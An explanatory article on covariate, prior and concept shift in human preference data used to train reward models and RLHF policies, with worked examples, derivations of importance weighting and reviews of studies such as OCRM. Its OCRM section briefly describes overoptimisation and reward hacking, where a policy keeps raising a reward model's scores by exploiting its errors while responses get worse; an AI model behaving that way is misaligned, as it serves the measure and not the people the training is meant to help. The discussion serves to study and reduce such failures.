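# Covariate, prior and concept shift in preference labels

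## Preference comparisons as data, and three ways data can shift

Developers of AI language models train them partly on human preference data, in which a rater compares two responses to a prompt and records which is better. Developers collect these comparisons in rounds, sometimes months apart. Between rounds, people may ask for different things, newer models may write the responses, and different raters may judge them. Machine learning researchers distinguish three kinds of shift in data: a change in the inputs (covariate shift), in the mix of labels (prior shift), or in the relation between input and label (concept shift). Each has its own corrections, and a correction that works for one can have no effect on another or make it worse.

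### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a rater's verdict. For example, the prompt might be a question about how vaccines work, with one response two sentences long and the other four paragraphs long. The prompt and responses are the input, and the verdict is the label. The rater usually picks a winner, though some collection forms also let the rater declare a tie or reject both responses as bad.

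The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that depend on the instructions, the rater's cultural context and the time available. Two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may prefer a confident but wrong answer.

The usual way to use comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model already fine-tuned on curated examples. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe the next two steps in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. First, the developers train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a single response and returns a score. Then they train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

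Raters supply verdicts and no scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It makes the chance that response A beats response B depend on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The left-hand side is the preference probability, which is the probability that raters prefer a given response for a given input. On the right, x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a score gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The formula doesn't cover ties or raters rejecting both responses.

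Training runs the formula backwards, from verdicts to scores. The loss for one comparison, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, write it, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total loss over all comparisons. Suppose 100 raters judge the same input and 73 of them choose A over B. The total loss for these comparisons is smallest when A scores about one point higher than B, which is the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 73% probability of being chosen. A reward model that is flexible enough therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data.

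Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that in real datasets, often at most one user has scored a given pair. The reward model therefore has to generalise from features that many inputs share, such as length, tone or amount of detail. What it learns about a feature depends on which inputs are in the data.

Some developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets out the DPO loss, which has the same form as the reward model's loss but replaces the score with a multiple of a log-ratio. This log-ratio is the logarithm of how much more probable the response is under the policy than under a reference model. A change in the comparisons affects the policy with or without a reward model.

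A reward model's scores are meaningful only as differences between responses to the same prompt. The appendix to *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes neither the differences between them nor the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on those differences. So if a model from January gives a response 3 points and a model from July gives it 2, that doesn't show whether raters have come to like it less. To measure drift with reward models, one should compare the gap between two responses to the same prompt.

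The formula also has limits. Raters as a group may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that no single set of scores can represent such a cycle. More relevant to drift, the usual training procedure treats each verdict as a noisy sample of one stable preference probability, an assumption that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk single out. Collecting more verdicts averages out noise around a stable value, but if preferences have undergone a lasting change in one direction, a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of a mixture of old and new preferences.

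### Four parts of a comparison

A distribution over whole comparisons is hard to reason about. It becomes easier if one splits it into steps, in the order in which a comparison comes about:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(rater | prompt, responses) × P(verdict | prompt, responses, rater)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds without any assumptions about the world. It is useful here because different people and systems determine the different parts. Users or developers write the prompts. One or two policies write the responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the case where one response comes from a base model and the other from a policy that the researcher controls. Whoever runs the collection assigns the raters, and the raters give the verdicts. Any of the four can change while the other three stay the same.

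Published factorisations tend to have three parts. Jian and Yang split the data within each group into prompt, response pair and verdict. Frauen and colleagues use medical-trial terms, calling the prompt the context, the response pair the treatment and the verdict the outcome. The rater should be a separate part because raters differ and the analyst often cannot see who they were. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF datasets open to analysis often include timestamps but only sometimes include rater identifiers.

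Without identifiers, the analyst observes an average:

P(verdict | input) = sum over raters of P(rater | input) × P(verdict | input, rater)

A preference probability is therefore always specific to a rater pool, meaning the people whose verdicts enter a collection round and their proportions. Raters are not always independent of what they judge, because on many platforms the person who writes the prompt also picks the winner. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more niche questions than other users, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers better. If more experts join the platform, the prompts, the responses and the tastes behind the verdicts all change together. Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove this dependence.

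### Covariate, prior and concept shift

The term "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), which applies it to any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, shows how broad this definition is with a two-class task in which every probability turns into its opposite. Preference labels would shift in the same way if raters in July reversed every preference they had held in January, and a reward model that had learned January's comparisons perfectly would then be wrong about every pair. To do anything useful, one has to say which part of the distribution changed and which part stayed the same.

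The "covariate" in covariate shift is a statistician's word for an input variable. Amos Storkey, who wrote the book's opening chapter, gives an example in which the input is a person's recent smoking habits and the label is whether that person has lung cancer five years later. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, P(x), but not the risk of cancer for a given habit, P(y | x). The total number of cancers can still fall, because fewer people have the dangerous habits.

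Prior shift occurs when P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Storkey calls it prior probability shift, and Michel calls it label shift. Storkey's example is a spam filter, where the proportion of spam in the incoming mail changes but what spam and ordinary mail each look like stays the same.

Storkey's list doesn't include concept shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) add it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and rate it the hardest of the three. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input gets a different label, or the same labels in different proportions. Michel mentions professional translators who follow slightly different conventions and so translate the same English sentence into different French.

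In the strict definition of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, concept shift also requires the distribution of inputs to stay fixed. They mention the case where the input distribution and the concept both change, but set it aside as rarer and, in their judgement at the time, impossible to solve. There is less reason to think this case is rare in preference data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models on unfamiliar preference data, compares datasets in which prompts, response styles and labelling policies all vary at once, and its diagnostics cannot attribute the loss of accuracy to any one of them. For preference data it is therefore more practical to use "concept shift" for any change in the preference probability for the same input, whether or not the distribution of inputs also changes.

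| Kind of shift | What changes between two sets of comparisons | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of inputs | The preference probability for each input |
| Prior shift | The share of each verdict | The distribution of inputs within each verdict |
| Concept shift | The preference probability for the same input | Nothing necessarily; under the strict definition, the distribution of inputs |

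New prompts and new responses both belong in the first row because they are part of the input. Raters are not part of the input, so changing them affects the data through the preference probability.

The table does not list the passage of time because time is a cause of shift, and any of the three kinds can occur over six months. Michel distinguishes between sorting shifts by the mathematical part that changes and sorting them by the real-world event that causes the change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same distinction when they list biased sampling and changing environments as causes of dataset shift.

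### Which way the cause runs

The definitions of covariate and prior shift look symmetric, and algebra gives no reason to prefer one to the other, since any joint distribution can be written as either P(x) P(y | x) or P(y) P(x | y). The difference between them is causal. Moreno-Torres and colleagues adopt Fawcett and Flach's distinction between problems where the input causes the label and problems where the label causes the input. Credit card fraud is their example of the first, because the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Medical diagnosis is usually the second, because the disease produces the symptoms from which a doctor or a program infers it.

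The causal direction determines which part we can expect to stay the same when something changes. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "prize" occurs in 8% of spam and 2% of other mail. A message with that word is then spam with probability 80%. If the share of spam falls to one fifth while the word stays as common within each class, the probability drops to 50%, and the relation that a filter learned from word to class no longer holds. Storkey concludes more generally that when the label causes the input, a model of P(y | x) may do very well while nothing changes and still fail once the label's frequency changes.

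The rater reads the prompt and both responses before giving a verdict, so the verdict cannot have shaped that text. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's causal diagram, arrows run from the prompt and responses to the value the rater privately assigns to each response, and from those values to the verdict. Verdicts can still affect the text of later comparisons, because developers train the policy on them and the policy then writes new responses for raters to compare. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, an optimised policy can therefore change the distribution of later comparisons.

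Under the strict definition of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, prior shift can occur only where the label causes the input, so it should not arise in preference data. If the share of some verdict changes, the inputs or the raters' preferences must have changed first, unless someone selected the stored comparisons by their verdicts.

### One name, several meanings

Researchers use these terms inconsistently, which is largely why Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper. They found "concept drift" used both for dataset shift as a whole and for concept shift in particular, and "population drift" used for covariate shift. One paper they reviewed defines covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), which most authors hold constant under that name. Another gives two conflicting definitions of covariate shift.

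Researchers have only recently applied these terms to preference comparisons, and the usage is not standardised. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates "prompt shift" from "response shift", a covariate shift in which other models have written the responses. In *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (2017), which concerns classifiers in general, "response shift" is a concept shift, in which P(y | x) changes while the inputs keep their distribution. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concentrates on "distributional shifts" in the preference probability alone, on the grounds that developers understand and control the process that produces prompts and responses.

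Jian and Yang's scheme has three levels (groups, prompts and preferences), and they use "covariate shift" only for the prompts. They hold the distribution of response pairs fixed because an existing dataset already contains its pairs. This makes sense for training on one such dataset, but it fits less well when we compare a January round with a July round, since a newer policy may have written July's responses to the same prompts.

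### Two rounds, and a fall from 65% to 45%

All these definitions compare two sets of data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, like Jian and Yang, compare the training data with the data the system receives in deployment, while a study of drift compares one collection round with the next. The same formulas apply to both comparisons, but the available labels differ. Storkey describes the standard problem as one in which the second set has no labels. Deployment is usually like that, because the developer can see what users ask and what the policy answers but has few or no verdicts on those answers. In a drift study, both rounds come with verdicts. A July round can also stand in for July's deployment, to the extent that its prompts and raters resemble that month's requests and users.

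In an invented example, a developer collects comparisons in January and again in July. One response in every pair is more detailed, and there are no ties. The more detailed response wins 65% of the comparisons in January and 45% in July.

Even to see this fall, the developer has to order the two responses in each record by something other than the outcome, in this case by their detail. Many preference datasets instead record a prompt, a winner and a loser, in that order. In standard DPO training, as Jian and Yang write it out, the winner always comes first and the label is +1 in every record, so the share of that label is 100% in both January and July.

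The fall would change a reward model's scores. A model that can tell responses apart only by which is more detailed would put the detailed response 0.62 points ahead if trained on January's comparisons, and 0.20 points behind if trained on July's. A policy that learns from the January model would drift towards longer explanations, and one that learns from the July model towards shorter ones. If the developer pools equal numbers of comparisons from both months, the detailed response wins 55% of the time and comes out 0.20 points ahead, which matches neither month.

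The drop from 65% to 45% does not by itself mean that raters have grown tired of detail. Each figure is an average, over the inputs in its round, of how likely raters were to prefer the more detailed response, weighted by how common each input was. Covariate shift, prior shift and concept shift can each produce this drop, so the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which occurred.

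## Changes in which prompts and responses are compared

Suppose the developer sorts the comparisons by type of prompt. In both months, the more detailed response wins 80% of the time on how-to prompts, such as how to descale a kettle, and 30% of the time on quick factual prompts, such as the boiling point of ethanol. Only the mix of prompts changes, from 70% how-to and 30% factual in January to 30% how-to and 70% factual in July.

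January: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

July: 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%

The new mix accounts for the whole fall, and the raters' preferences have not changed. If a developer mistook the fall for a new preference for brevity and trained the policy to give shorter how-to answers, the training would go against the raters' preferences, because they still choose the more detailed how-to answer four times out of five.

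Trained on either round, a reward model that can distinguish the two types of prompt scores the detailed response 1.39 points higher than the other response on how-to prompts and 0.85 points lower on factual ones. Its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the winner the higher score, still changes between rounds. Even a model that has every preference probability exactly right reaches 77% in January and 73% in July, because raters split 80:20 on how-to prompts and only 70:30 on factual ones. Some of the accuracy that a reward model loses on new inputs may therefore come from raters being more evenly split rather than from errors in the model.

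### Prompt shift, response shift and the choice of pairs

The mix of prompts can change when a product launches in a new country, gains a coding tool or loses its student users for the summer. In pure prompt shift, the policies still answer any given prompt as they did before, so the responses in the dataset change only because the prompts do.

In response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses change, usually because a newer policy writes them, so checking only the prompts would not reveal the shift. This too can produce the fall from 65% to 45%. Suppose raters like length up to 300 words and dislike it beyond that, so that the more detailed response wins 75% of the time when it is within the limit and 25% of the time when it is over. With January's policy, the more detailed response is within the limit in 80% of pairs, and it wins 65% overall. July's policy is wordier, so the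 more detailed response is within the limit in only 40% of pairs, and it wins 45% overall.

Changing the rule for choosing pairs can also cause shift. In January the developer might show raters two random responses from the policy. In July it might generate eight and show the shortest and the longest, or the two that the current reward model scores most similarly. This is response shift, because raters see different pairs even though the prompts and the policy are the same. If the new rule also drops some prompts, for instance because all eight responses to them are nearly identical, it causes prompt shift as well. This analysis applies only to rules that depend on the text alone. A rule that discards ties, for example, selects comparisons by their labels.

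### How a reward model can fail while preferences stay fixed

A reward model that has learned the correct preference probability for every input stays correct when the mix of inputs changes. Real reward models haven't learned all of these probabilities correctly, for several reasons.

Limited data is one reason a change in prompts can matter. January's round may contain only ten comparisons about tax law. If raters prefer the detailed response 30% of the time, it will still win at least half of the ten comparisons in about 15% of samples. A reward model that learns from one of these samples makes a mistake that has little effect in January, when tax questions are rare, but a much larger effect in July if they have become common.

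A model can also be too simple to represent the true preferences. The model that takes into account only which response is more detailed, and not the type of prompt, learns from January's data to prefer the more detailed response. It is right about 65% of January's comparisons but only 45% of July's, and the July figure is worse than chance. More data from January wouldn't help, because the model can't represent opposite preferences for different types of prompt. Reweighting January's comparisons to match July's mix would help, because the model would then learn the preference that holds for most of July's comparisons.

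Neither remedy works for inputs that are absent from the training data. In the 300-word example, suppose each extra 100 words adds one point to a response's true score up to 300 words and subtracts one point after that. A developer trains a reward model only on responses of 50 to 250 words. The model learns, correctly for those responses, that 100 words are worth a point. Given a pair of responses with 300 and 500 words, raters prefer the shorter one with a probability of 88%, because its true score is two points higher. If the model extends the linear trend it has learned, it scores the longer response two points higher and predicts that raters will prefer that one with a probability of 88%.

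Testing on held-out comparisons from the same round would not reveal the problem, because those responses are short too. A more flexible model would not fix it either, since a curve that keeps rising after 300 words and one that starts to fall there fit the short responses equally well. The failure is likely in practice because a policy that earns a point for every 100 words will write longer responses, which moves the next round's inputs towards the region where the reward model is wrong.

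### Single scores and pairwise preferences

A change of policy can alter the fitted scores even when data are unlimited. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model reads one response at a time, so its score has to sum up how that response fares against the others in the training data. A chess rating similarly sums up a player's results against many opponents, and it may change if the opponents are different.

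They instead propose a pairwise preference model, which takes the prompt and both responses together and returns the probability that the first response is preferred. If the model fits perfectly, its output is the true preference probability, regardless of how often the pair occurred in training.

An appendix shows how the dependence arises. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy's responses, but not necessarily the win rate in each pair. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 80%. If the policy generates all three equally often, each has an average win rate of 50%, and the three scores are equal. Now suppose a new policy generates B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. A and C are both compared with B more often, and A usually wins while C usually loses. The best fit then puts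 A 0.31 points above B and B 0.31 points above C. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will choose A over C 65% of the time, although they still choose C 80% of the time.

Munos and colleagues state in their main text that a reward model depends on the policy that generated its data, but their theorem proves this only for preferences that no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can capture. A single set can capture the preferences in the example of how-to and factual prompts, so with unlimited data a flexible reward model would learn the same scores from January as from July. In that example, the scores can differ between months if data is scarce or the model is too simple.

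Munos and colleagues claim that, over repeated rounds of data collection, developers have to relearn a reward model from scratch but can keep a preference model and add new data to it. This seems too strong for real systems. They concede that a preference model still depends on the data distribution when data are finite or the model is approximate. Their guarantee also covers only prompts and responses that can occur in the training data, so a preference model trained on short responses has no more basis than a reward model for judging a 500-word response.

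### Tests with shifted prompts and responses

To measure how much covariate shift reduces accuracy, a researcher has to change the inputs while keeping the basis for the verdicts the same. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, did this with a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and a set of English summaries that people had already compared. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, kept the original verdicts, and averaged the results over the three languages. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right.

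| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

This model lost more than three times as much accuracy on new responses as on new prompts. It seems to have made little use of the prompt. In a second test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Accuracy fell less than they had expected even when the prompts were completely random. When they scrambled the responses lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident on text only somewhat unlike its training data. Under heavy scrambling, its confidence dropped too.

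However, nobody relabeled the summaries after translation. A clumsy translation can make the better summary the worse one, and the original label is then wrong. LeVine and colleagues raise the same doubt about their heavily scrambled text.

The following year, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* compared ordinary, explicit reward models with the implicit kind that DPO produces, which uses the log-ratio as the score. To test prompt shift, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same labellers had judged. To test response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with verdicts derived from GPT-4's ratings. Two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote new responses, and GPT-4 judged them under the original protocol. This keeps the preference probabilities fixed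 as long as GPT-4 had not changed in the meantime.

The implicit model did worse than the explicit one under both shifts. In broader tests across datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on unshifted data and in over 90% on shifted data. The difference also affected the policy, Gemma-2B. After two rounds of further training, in which both the prompts and the policy's responses moved away from the reward model's training data, Gemma-2B beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of length-adjusted comparisons when an explicit model had supplied the rewards, and in 11.1% when an implicit one had.

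Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, cast doubt on whether this advantage of explicit reward models holds under covariate shift in general, by testing two kinds of shift separately. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For one test, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses or translate them into French or Spanish. For the other, they used existing maths and code datasets.

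| Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unchanged | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Their explanation for the advantage on reworded responses concerns what happens in one step of training. An explicit reward model represents the prompt and response together as a list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. If training leaves these representations fixed, a step on one comparison changes the score of some other response by

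change in score = c × h(other) · (h(winner) − h(loser)), with c > 0

The score of the other response rises if its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's in this sense. Representations largely reflect meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the winner rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens (pieces of words) the responses share. If the paraphrase uses different tokens, its score can fall while the winner's rises.

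In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and always labeled the agreeing ones as preferred. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models were ranking nearly all the paraphrases backwards.

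The figures for maths and code show that the advantage doesn't carry over to new subjects. When Razin and colleagues trained on maths and tested on general chat and code, both kinds of reward model scored 51 or 52%, barely better than chance. A reward model's accuracy on reworded text is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new mix of prompts. The tests on new subjects also isolate the change in prompts and responses less well than the paraphrase tests do, because they use other datasets with their own preference labels.

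### Transfer from one dataset to another

The same difficulty affects a larger comparison in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (May 2026), which studies weak-to-strong training. In this method, a small model learns from a dataset's own labels, then labels further comparisons to train a larger model. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In one experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters labelled comparisons from HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, for a Llama model with 8 billion. The larger model then reached 75.7% on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons, 68.7% on UltraFeedback and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, the last two being other helpfulness datasets.

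The weak teacher is only part of the reason. When the larger model learned from HelpSteer3's own verdicts, it still reached only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, against 72.6% for the same model trained on Anthropic Helpful. Across all the dataset pairs in the study, moving to another dataset lowered performance by 5.2 points on average, even with the original verdicts. Replacing those verdicts with the small model's labels lowered it by another 1.2 points under the simplest method. The researchers cut that second loss to 0.2 points by penalizing the model for moving its internal representations away from their state before this training. The penalty cannot reduce the 5.2-point loss, which they measured without any weak labels.

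Those 5.2 points may not be due to covariate shift alone, because the datasets differ in both their inputs and their annotation protocols. The average prompt has 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, and the average preferred response has 389 and 56 tokens, respectively. Anthropic's raters chose between two responses, whereas HelpSteer3 combines graded preferences from several annotators and UltraFeedback relies on GPT-4's ratings along several dimensions. A different protocol can reverse the preference on the same input, which is concept shift. Even a reward model that had learned HelpSteer3's preference probabilities perfectly for every possible input could therefore do badly on Anthropic Helpful.

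The study's datasets also include a real gap similar to the one between January and July. The longer response is preferred in 59% of comparisons in Anthropic Helpful and 43% in Anthropic Harmless. The two datasets contain different requests, as in the how-to and factual example, but they also differ in the grounds for preferring a response, since one is about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. Either difference could contribute to the gap. A developer who releases a new policy and rewrites the rating instructions in the same month creates the same problem in its own data.

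## Reweighting old comparisons to match new ones

Suppose that in July the developer has new prompts and responses but hasn't yet paid anyone to judge them. If only the inputs have changed since January, January's verdicts are still valid, and the developer can reuse them by reweighting the January comparisons in training to match July's inputs. How-to prompts then count for less and factual prompts count for more. This method, called importance weighting, doesn't require any verdicts from July.

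### Deriving the weights

The developer wants a reward model with a low average loss on July's comparisons. That average is a sum over all possible inputs and verdicts:

July loss = Σ P_July(input) × P_July(verdict | input) × loss(input, verdict)

Without July verdicts, the developer has no way to estimate the second factor, so it uses January's instead:

July loss = Σ P_July(input) × P_January(verdict | input) × loss(input, verdict)  **← assumes an unchanged preference probability**

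The two lines are equal only under covariate shift. The next step is pure algebra. It multiplies and divides by the probability of the input in January:

July loss = Σ P_January(input) × P_January(verdict | input) × [P_July(input) / P_January(input)] × loss(input, verdict)

The first two factors multiply to the probability of drawing that comparison in January. The July loss is therefore an average over January's comparisons, with each loss multiplied by the ratio in brackets. This ratio, the importance weight, is above 1 for inputs that have become more common and below 1 for those that have become rarer.

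The last step divides by P_January(input), so it fails for any input that can occur in July but could not occur in January. The support condition requires that every input possible in the new data also be possible in the old data.

Developers can also weight comparisons by rater group, by age or by verdict, but those schemes rest on different assumptions. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes the last of these, weighting by verdict, for labels in general.

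### What the weights do in the example

How-to prompts fell from 70% of the comparisons to 30%, so each January comparison of that type gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Factual prompts rose from 30% to 70% and get 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. The weighted share of comparisons that the more detailed response wins is then

0.7 × 0.43 × 80% + 0.3 × 2.33 × 30% = 45%

This is July's figure, calculated entirely from January's verdicts. The simple reward model, whose only input is which response is more detailed, now scores the detailed response 0.20 points lower than the other response instead of 0.62 points higher. Its accuracy on July's comparisons rises from 45% to 55%.

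The correction makes the estimates noisier. If January's round had 10,000 comparisons, 3,000 of them were about factual prompts, and those 3,000 now carry 70% of the total weight. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² / 17,619, or about 5,700. As a rule of thumb, the weighted data give estimates about as precise as 5,700 equally weighted comparisons would.

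Real inputs rarely fall into two neat types, so a common way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it sees equally many of each and gives an input a probability d of being new, the weight is d / (1 − d). In the example, a good classifier would give factual prompts a 70% probability of coming from July, so their weight would be 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, as before. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses the same formula to filter corrupted training data for control systems.

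### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

When developers train a policy against a fixed reward model, the scores often keep rising after people stop seeing improvement in the responses, or even while the responses get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats it as response shift. The reward model was trained on the starting model's responses, and the policy's responses resemble those less as training continues. The paper assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human preferences exactly, so its best fit depends on which responses it is fitted to.

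Response shift has one convenient feature. Both policies are language models, which assign a probability to any text, so the developer can calculate the weights without a classifier. For a comparison of responses A and B, the weight is

w = [π_new(A | prompt) × π_new(B | prompt)] / [π_old(A | prompt) × π_old(B | prompt)]

where π_old is the starting model and π_new the current policy. The full ratio also has the probability of the prompt and the preference probability in both numerator and denominator, and these cancel. Cancelling the preference probability is the same assumption as in the marked line of the derivation.

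In principle, every update to the policy requires new weights and a new reward model. That would take far too much computation, so their method, OCRM, alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. The first reward model learns from the original comparisons with equal weights, and the policy trains against it for 100,000 responses. The developer then calculates how probable each original response is under the current policy, reweights the original comparisons accordingly and trains a second reward model on them. The policy continues training against this second model, and the cycle can repeat. OCRM never collects new responses or verdicts for the reward model.

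OCRM also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Standard RLHF uses the starting model as the reference throughout training, while OCRM uses the policy as it stood when the latest reward model was trained, because the new reward model should be accurate on that policy's outputs.

Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot instructions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters, a common way to save money in such studies. It labelled the training pairs (278,496 for the summaries) and judged the finished policies against reference responses. The table gives each policy's win rate, and OCRM used three rounds of reward-model and policy training. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

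| Task and policy | Starting model | DPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9%* | 79.8%* |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

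*With GRPO, a related algorithm, in place of PPO.

OCRM beat PPO in every comparison, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and by about 3 on chat. Only the first row is an average over several runs. In a separate test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the verdicts and judged the results, and the win rate was 70.4% with OCRM against 57.0% with PPO. OCRM takes little extra training time, 653 minutes in total against 549 for PPO alone.

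### How much of the gain comes from the weights

It is less clear that the weights are responsible. In a single run on summaries with Pythia 1B, PPO reached 59.6% and OCRM 71.7%. When Ackermann and colleagues kept the first reward model and moved only the reference for the penalty, the policy reached 67.5%, so about two thirds of the gain came without any reweighting. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between runs. Across the three runs in the first row of the table, the standard deviation is 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM.

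The weights were also close to uniform. To reduce noise, Ackermann and colleagues capped each ratio at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no comparison can have a weight above 1.0023. A pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write than the old one still has a weight of 0.986. Ratios for long responses can be far more extreme, so some comparisons may lose a noticeable part of their weight, but the correction is still much weaker than the one in the formula. Raising the exponent to 0.03 strengthens it, but the win rate showed no clear trend across the exponents they tried.

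A useful control would be to retrain the reward model with all weights equal to 1, and their ablations don't include it. Retraining could help even if the weights did nothing, because a new reward model has different random errors from the last one, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old errors may lose some of that advantage.

Ackermann and colleagues' toy experiment is better evidence for the weighting itself. The policy chooses a point on a plane, and the reward model is a neural network with four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward. Retraining with the full weights made the reward model more accurate around the policy's current choices. PPO stalled with the original reward model, but with the retrained one it came close to the best possible policy in three rounds.

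*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a test of OCRM by other researchers, also on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1B. Adding OCRM to Dr.GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6% in a single run. This result supports OCRM as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. The researchers describe OCRM as retraining the reward model on the current policy's responses, whereas the original method reweights old ones, so they may have tested a slightly different method.

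### Inputs missing from the old data

Suppose the product gains a coding tool, and a tenth of July's prompts ask for code. If January's round has no coding prompts, the developer has no coding comparisons to give extra weight to. The developer can still calculate a weighted loss, but it covers only the other nine tenths of July's inputs. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which applies the same kind of weighting to advertising systems, states that its reward model targets the new distribution only where the old data have some coverage.

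Reweighting also cannot help the reward model trained only on responses of 50 to 250 words, because none of its comparisons shows that raters dislike responses longer than 300 words.

Ackermann and colleagues point out that language models formally meet the support condition, because they give every possible response a probability above zero. This is true only if the developer samples from the model's full distribution rather than just the most likely tokens. Even then, meeting the condition may be of little use. If the old policy produces a certain kind of response once in a million times, a round of 10,000 comparisons, with 20,000 responses, has a 2% chance of containing even one.

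Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, warn against confusing missing coverage with thin coverage. Capping large weights can steady an estimate when relevant examples are rare. If there are no relevant examples, the data can't determine the answer, and steadying the estimate doesn't make it more accurate. The remedy is to collect verdicts on the new kind of input, or at least to report a range of possible answers.

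### Ratios that multiply over tokens

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so small differences between two policies compound. If the new policy makes each token 1.02 times as likely as the old one did, it makes a 300-token response 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380, times as likely. For a pair of such responses, the two ratios multiply to about 145,000.

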